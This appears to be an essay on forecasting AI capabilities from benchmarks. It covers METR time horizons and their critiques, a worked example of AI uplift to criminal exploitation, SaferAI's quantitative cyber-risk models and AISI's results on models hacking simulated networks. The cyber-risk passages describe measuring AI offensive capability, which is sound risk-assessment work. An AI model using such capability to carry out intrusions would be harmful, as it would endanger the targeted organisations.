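GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the original suite and 61 times on the new one. METR also changed its testing software, but separate checks showed that this had a relatively small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the original ones in their distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

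The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is within the original confidence interval, so the two suites don't contradict each other. But the difference matters for a forecast, because a horizon that doubles every 109 days grows about 1,000-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 5,000-fold. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though this comparison reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.

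METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If these estimates are consistently too high, recent models will appear to have improved faster than they did. Random errors in individual times are a smaller concern because the suite's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so these errors have little effect on the long-run trend.

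Another uncertainty is how difficulty rises with task length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than METR's formula did. On their curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their results are a reason for caution about treating every doubling as an equal advance.

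### How precise the horizons are

The METR author who was puzzled by SWE-Lancer also published a list of METR's caveats in January 2026, because people kept reading too much into the results. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them, but a 10% lead over the previous best model means very little.

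Some of the uncertainty comes from choices about how to measure human times. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of people's times would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25% on average. Counting failed attempts would raise them too, since a task can take more than six hours if someone gives up on it after six. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. More skilled engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have finished faster, which would lower the estimates.

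Reliability is a separate problem, because a 50% success rate is too low for most work and the fitted curve is unreliable far from its midpoint. METR calculates the horizon for every success rate from the same two parameters, h and β, so a model that improves only at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because its curve becomes flatter. By one estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be below 1%, or even a perfect agent would appear to fall short.

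The author also warned against speculating about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to work entirely alone, and METR's tasks don't distinguish between the two. Forecasts of horizons this long also depend heavily on other assumptions. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing only the assumption about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

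The author still stood by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six or seven months. Extending that trend gives a horizon of one working month in 2030. This projection covers software and research tasks. For making coffee in the real world, which the author gave as a contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was only about two minutes.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

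Some critics object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but regards this premise as flawed. Digging a ditch and finding the error in a long proof might both take a week, but most healthy adults could dig the ditch, and very few could find the error even in a year. Someone can know how long a task takes without knowing what makes it hard or whether AI is weak in that respect.

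METR avoids the simplest version of this problem by excluding long tasks that are easy to divide. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault. Within software, this makes human time a fairly good guide to difficulty. It is much less clear that an hour of debugging is comparable to an hour of negotiation.

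A related objection is that automatic scoring excludes the most important problems, such as choosing a new scientific question, because nobody knows in advance what a correct answer would be. This point is largely conceded in the January caveats. Developers train models heavily on automatically scored problems, so to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to design more realistic problems than the AI companies do.

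METR's main defence is that the trend has held over several years, and a trend can be useful for prediction without a theory of why it holds. In its original paper, METR scored each task's messiness by counting how many of 16 features it had, such as a changing environment or serious consequences for mistakes. Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. This is encouraging, although the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8. METR put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15, so the test didn't cover the kind of work that critics have in mind.

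Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and for timing a small and biased sample of people. The people METR timed have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know little about the project behind each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer. A colleague experienced with the project might need much less time. This affects the length of every time horizon, but it would distort the trend only if the extra time varied with the length of the task.

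Ho's article is largely about the context that AI models lack. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people who had access to models with hour-long time horizons still wrote their own. Ho looked at some emails from the previous year and concluded that an AI would have lacked information about earlier conversations or about what the sender wanted, which was a bigger obstacle than writing the text.

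Researchers could record more about each task than its length, such as what it costs, how clearly the instructions define success, and how much help an AI needs from a person, and then check which of these best predict failure. If vague two-hour tasks are much harder than precise ones, a benchmark made mostly of precise tasks overstates the horizon for ordinary work. However, a task described by eight numbers is harder to picture than a two-hour task, and fitting a forecast to that many properties would require many more tasks.

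Cost may be the most practical measure to add. Programmers willing to do long tasks without AI are increasingly hard to find, and they could work as usual if a task's size were measured by the cost of their time plus the cost of the AI they use. But the price of AI falls quickly, so the measured size of the same task would fall too.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure in dollars that METR has tried. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money that buys the same improvement from a human as from an AI agent. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Because the measure records partial progress, researchers can use it on problems with no clear pass mark.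 Each result still applies only to the problem tested, so an expenditure horizon pooled across problems would depend on which problems were chosen, as a pooled time horizon does.

### The latest measurements

By 2026, the best models were completing too many of METR's longest tasks for METR to measure their time horizons reliably. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

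METR published new results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

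These two tasks are closer to what critics had asked for than any in the earlier suites. The results confirm that a time horizon based on programming would overstate what models can do in other parts of AI research, but measuring how quickly judgement is improving would require results from several generations of models.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth rates differ too. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's trend would imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew far more slowly than that trend between June and October 2026. If real work were harder only by a constant factor, as Kwa predicted, the two would have grown at the same rate. But this slower growth was measured over only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which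 would hold down the measured horizon. Measuring a separate horizon on a fixed set of tasks in each domain, as the UK AI Security Institute does for cybersecurity, would at least keep the difficulty of the work from changing.

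## Forecasting from benchmarks chosen for the question

Lifland and colleagues advise forecasters to extrapolate raw scores on benchmarks from the domain they are forecasting. This removes the need for an average task, but forecasters have to find a benchmark relevant to their question and work out what a score on it means outside the benchmark.

Their figures for HotpotQA show one advantage of raw scores. ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. Converting these points into compute-equivalent gains requires an estimate of how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which is unrelated to either scaffold.

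Lifland and colleagues also proposed testing combinations of enhancements on a fixed base model, though they warned that this could be difficult in practice. A full forecast along these lines has seven steps:

1. Name the outcome, including who is using the AI and by what date.
2. Choose benchmarks that bear on that outcome, before looking at which ones show the largest gains.
3. Hold the base model fixed, if the question is about a published or stolen model. If it is about the best AI available, record progress in base models separately.
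4. Test each enhancement alone and in combination with the others.
5. Report every score with its cost and its uncertainty.
6. Extend each benchmark's series separately.
7. Estimate what the forecast scores imply for the outcome.

### An invented example

Suppose a company published a model in 2023, and a risk assessor in 2026 wants to know how useful it will be to criminals in 2028, measured by the chance that a criminal group using the model exploits a flaw in a small company's server. The assessor finds a benchmark of 200 tasks that each require a model to exploit a real software flaw.

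Three relevant enhancements have come out since the model's release: a fine-tuning dataset in 2024, a scaffold in 2025 and a debugging tool in 2026. The assessor tests all eight combinations:

| Enhancements | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 16% |
| Scaffold | 18% |
| Debugger | 11% |
| Fine-tuning and scaffold | 25% |
| Fine-tuning and debugger | 18% |
| Scaffold and debugger | 27% |
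| All three | 37% |

Tested separately, the enhancements add 6, 8 and 1 points, which would suggest a score of 25% with all three together. The real score is 37%, because a model can't do much with a debugger until a scaffold lets it run a program, look at the result and try again. An assessor who tested the debugger alone would have dismissed it.

The comparison should also account for cost. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with the plain model and $4 with all three enhancements. For $4, the plain model could make 40 attempts at each task. If at least one of the 40 succeeded on 20% of the tasks, an attacker who can recognise a success should compare 37% with 20%, not with 10%.

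The best score was 10% in 2023, 16% in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The assessor extrapolates the odds of success, which keeps the forecast below 100%. The odds have grown by a factor of about 1.75 a year, and two more years at that rate would bring the score to 64%. With 200 tasks, the 37% score has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and the rate of growth could also change. If the odds grow by a factor of between 1.35 and 2.2 a year, the score in 2028 will be between 52% and 74%.

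A second forecaster has only the average of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 10% | 37% |
| Trivia | 50% | 68% |
| Translation | 70% | 71% |
| School maths | 80% | 87% |
| Editing | 60% | 62% |
| Average | 54% | 65% |

The average rose by 11 points in three years, so the second forecaster expects about 7 more by 2028. Adding that increase to the exploitation benchmark's score gives 44%. Working in odds gives the same answer, so the error doesn't come from using a straight line.

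To turn scores into outcomes, both forecasters ask the same experts how often a criminal group would succeed. The experts say 20% without AI or with a model that scores 10%, 30% with a model that scores 40%, 50% with one that scores 70%, and 60% with one that scores 90%. Interpolating between these estimates gives a success rate of 46% for the first forecast, with a range of 38% to 52%, and 33% for the second. If criminals try this 1,000 times a year and the rest of the attack works one time in ten, the first forecaster expects 46 successful attacks and the second expects 33. There would be 20 without AI, so the forecast based on the average misses half of the increase.

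This example is kind to the first forecaster, because the benchmark is relevant, its scores rise smoothly and the experts agree with each other.

### From Cybench scores to malware

SaferAI, the organisation the draft was written for, has since worked mainly on the last step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises in breaking into prepared systems. The time the fastest human team needed to solve each exercise gives a rough ranking by difficulty.

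The study focused on one step of an attack on a large corporation, in which criminals who have already got in with a targeted email create malware and install it. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts looked at five exercises, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 and 330 minutes. For each one, they estimated the step's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest an attacker's AI model could solve. They then discussed their answers in two groups and revised them.

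The results suggested that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. For an exercise that took 42 minutes, one group's revised estimates averaged about 42% and the other's about 28%. The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles would help only a little.

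The results come from only five experts, because two others misunderstood the question, and the experts had 15 minutes for each exercise. The members of each group had also talked to each other, so the sample is in some ways closer to two opinions than to five. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommended more direct tests, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with access to an AI model.

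### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expanded the pilot into a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It is meant to support claims that other people can check, such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". If the method predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the real figure hardly changes, something in the risk model is wrong. The method suits harms with a traceable sequence of events, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for more diffuse ones, such as disruption to the labour market.

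Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they calculated

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step. If either of two independent techniques would work for a step, the chance of completing it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Because the factors are multiplied, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high.

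They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted benchmarks that were still hard for AI, credible, relevant to real attacks, scored by fixed rules and possible to rank by difficulty. Most of the others used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the grading. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them.

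The largest estimated increase in risk from the AI of 2025 was for phishing by amateurs, though neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people. In their written reasons, the estimators mentioned AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about targets. They may well be right, but the benchmarks don't measure those abilities either, so the estimators must have relied on what they already knew about AI.

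The method also takes a lot of work. Nine experts provided estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

On the ransomware scenario, which has both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human ones gave much larger increases in total risk than the model's, in places more than ten times larger. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI reduced the risk, partly because their ranges were narrower than those for attacks without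 AI and so left out the rare but very expensive cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether language models can do this job by having them estimate the published success rates of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and a third benchmark, CyberGym. It also compares their estimates with those of SaferAI's human panels. The benchmark test can show whether a model estimates benchmark results well, but not whether it estimates the damage caused by AI-assisted attacks well, because nobody has a comparable list of correct answers for that damage.

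A larger problem is that one of the two benchmarks, Cybench, can no longer measure improvement in the best models. When SaferAI's researchers made their estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks. Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete all of them, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. A better model would therefore get the same estimates as Mythos for the factors based on Cybench. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter doubts that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are very informative about its potential impact. A member of the project agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach. The project plans to add other evidence, including tests on simulated networks.

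### A cyber horizon that left its own trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI progress in cybersecurity with a single series. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its researchers give AI models self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws, and estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which the researchers measured for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

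In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

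Before those two results, AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any one model. When it left out a single model, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range reflects how well the line fits models that already exist, and it couldn't have been used to predict the next two. A sensible forecast would have had a much wider range.

The size of the jump is also hard to measure. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the results can't show at what length either model would start to fail.

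AISI could calculate these horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, models succeed too often. Using a fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but the results understate what a determined attacker could do. In longer exercises on simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

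Those exercises provide a second, more realistic kind of evidence. One of them requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the other network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the AI started with access to them.

The cyber series was still useful, even though its trend did not hold. Epoch AI's general index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, so someone who watched only that index would have had little reason to revise a forecast about hacking in 2026. AISI's results gave a clear reason. Averaging hacking with software would have done little harm, since the skills are related and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. An average that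 also included trivia and translation would have missed much more.

### Attainable scores, one benchmark at a time

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts raw scores from training compute, with a separate curve for each of six benchmarks. It estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below, as a guide to what a developer can achieve with good post-training. The curve is

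q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the logarithm of the base model's training compute and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The lowest possible score is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L, so a benchmark can level off below 100%. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% |
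| MATH Level 5 (difficult maths problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

The average is 60%, which is within five points of the estimate for only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

The researchers tested whether these curves hold for later models. They divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. If a curve still holds, 2% of the new models should score above it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. On the maths benchmark, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the old curve.

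This is encouraging for single benchmarks, though the test was fairly easy. Each new period lasted only three months, and the researchers made predictions only within the range of compute they had already seen. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. A harder test used about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves mostly stayed above the best new scores, except again in maths.

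The researchers also estimated the scores that models with 13 billion parameters could attain at the start and end of the period their data covers. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can apparently learn to solve difficult maths problems but can't store as many facts as larger ones. An early forecast based only on the maths curve would have been badly wrong about maths, and one based on the average of the two benchmarks would have been wrong about both.

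These curves show what developers achieve with a given amount of compute, including with base models built after the leak, so they are imperfect evidence on SaferAI's question about a leaked model. A rising maths curve could reflect better base models, better post-training or both. To separate them, someone would have to keep applying new post-training methods to the same old model.

The researchers could recover nearly the same curves by evaluating only selected models, using about 20% of the compute, or as little as 5% for GPQA and MuSR.

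### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A forecast based on one benchmark is more exposed to that benchmark's defects than a forecast that averages forty. One such defect is contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

*Prescriptive Scaling* checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on two sets of maths problems. If models released after the 2025 AIME competition had trained on its questions, they should do better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older benchmark, would suggest. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), so the researchers found no clear sign of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount. A forecaster can run the same kind of check on any benchmark if a similar,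 older one exists.

Faulty questions are another problem. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, found tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. Suppose that the tests for 15% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. A perfect model would score 85%. As real models approach 85%, their scores level off, and a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will think that progress has slowed. A score of 92% would be even more misleading, because a model could only reach it by giving wrong answers that the faulty tests accept, perhaps from memory.

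Before extending a series, a forecaster should read a sample of the tasks that the best models fail. Starting to test models on a harder benchmark before they reach the top of the old one also helps. If a few models have been tested on both, the forecaster can see how the scores correspond and continue the series. SaferAI's risk models included no harder benchmark to succeed Cybench when Mythos completed it.

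### Why averages are easier to predict

Owen found in 2024 that forecasters can predict average performance over many tasks from training compute more accurately than performance on single tasks. This is a serious objection to choosing one benchmark, but it is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the forecasts for n tasks each have a typical error of s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

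s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The average forecast has a smaller error because forecasts that are too high on some tasks offset forecasts that are too low on others. With 25 tasks and an error of 15 points on each, the error of the average is only 3 points if the errors are uncorrelated, and about 7 points if their correlation is 0.2.

The cancelling doesn't improve the forecast for any single task. Suppose the scores on the 25 tasks typically differ from their average by 20 points. Someone who predicts the average to within 3 points and uses it as the forecast for one task will typically be wrong by about 20. A forecast from the task's own history, with its error of 15, would be better. Owen's finding is a good reason to use averages for questions about averages, such as how fast AI is improving overall.

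A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it should be easier to predict than the result on a single question and harder to predict than an average over several benchmarks. The results of *Prescriptive Scaling* fit this pattern, with four stable benchmarks and two less stable ones. However, *Prescriptive Scaling* predicts the best scores rather than typical ones, so it doesn't test Owen's finding directly. It also cites work in which accuracy followed simple curves when researchers controlled how the models were trained, and other work that tries to identify in advance which tasks are predictable.

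A forecaster can also combine the benchmark's own trend with a general index. Suppose the trend predicts 75% with an error of 15 points, and the index predicts 60% with an error of 20. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each forecast by one divided by its squared error. That gives the trend 64% of the weight and produces a forecast of 70%, with an error of 12 points. When the benchmark has only two or three results, the trend's error will be much larger and most of the weight should go to the index.

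### Between one benchmark and one average

The simplest compromise is a small set of tests for each domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and keeps the results for each field separate. Benchmarks in the same domain tend to have correlated errors, so averaging them reduces the error only modestly. If four benchmarks each have an error of 15 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has an error of about 12 points. The larger benefit is that three benchmarks remain if one becomes too easy or turns out to be faulty. GDPval's results for individual occupations could serve a similar purpose for paid work.

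Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe each question by what it demands instead of by the benchmark it came from. They wrote instructions for rating a question on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, how unusual the question is, and how much work it involves. They had a language model rate the roughly 16,000 questions in their ADeLe collection, which come from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with human ones.

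They then tested 15 language models and estimated the level each could handle on every scale. In their simplified example, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands those abilities at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The model's average ability is higher than the question's average demand, so comparing averages would wrongly predict success.

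The profiles also show why a benchmark can be harder without requiring more ability. A question with ten simple additions needs no more mathematical ability than a question with one. But a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rate the longer question as a larger volume of work, not as harder mathematics.

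The most useful result for forecasting is that a predictor based on the demand ratings was better than predictors based on the text alone at identifying which questions a model would answer correctly, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. In the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while reasoning training mainly improved logic, mathematics, learning and understanding other people's thoughts. A forecaster could use this to estimate which tasks an enhancement will help before anyone has tested it on them.

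Zhou and colleagues worked with questions that a model can answer in text. It is less clear how to rate an eight-hour break-in, because its demands depend on what the model finds along the way. A profile also describes a model together with the tools it had during the test. If the model later gets a web browser, which could make up for missing knowledge, the forecaster would need a new profile.

Someone who prefers a general index can get part of the same benefit if its publisher releases the residuals, the differences between each model's actual scores and the scores that the index predicts. The four-axis extension of Epoch AI's method reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. Suppose an index predicts that the next Claude model will score 60% on software repair, and the last three Claude models scored 6, 8 and 10 points more than predicted. A forecast of about 68% is more sensible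 than 60%. Residuals from other developers' models would show how far such forecasts usually miss. The correction depends on the next model being unusual in the same way as the last three, which is a reasonable assumption unless it is given a tool that they didn't have.
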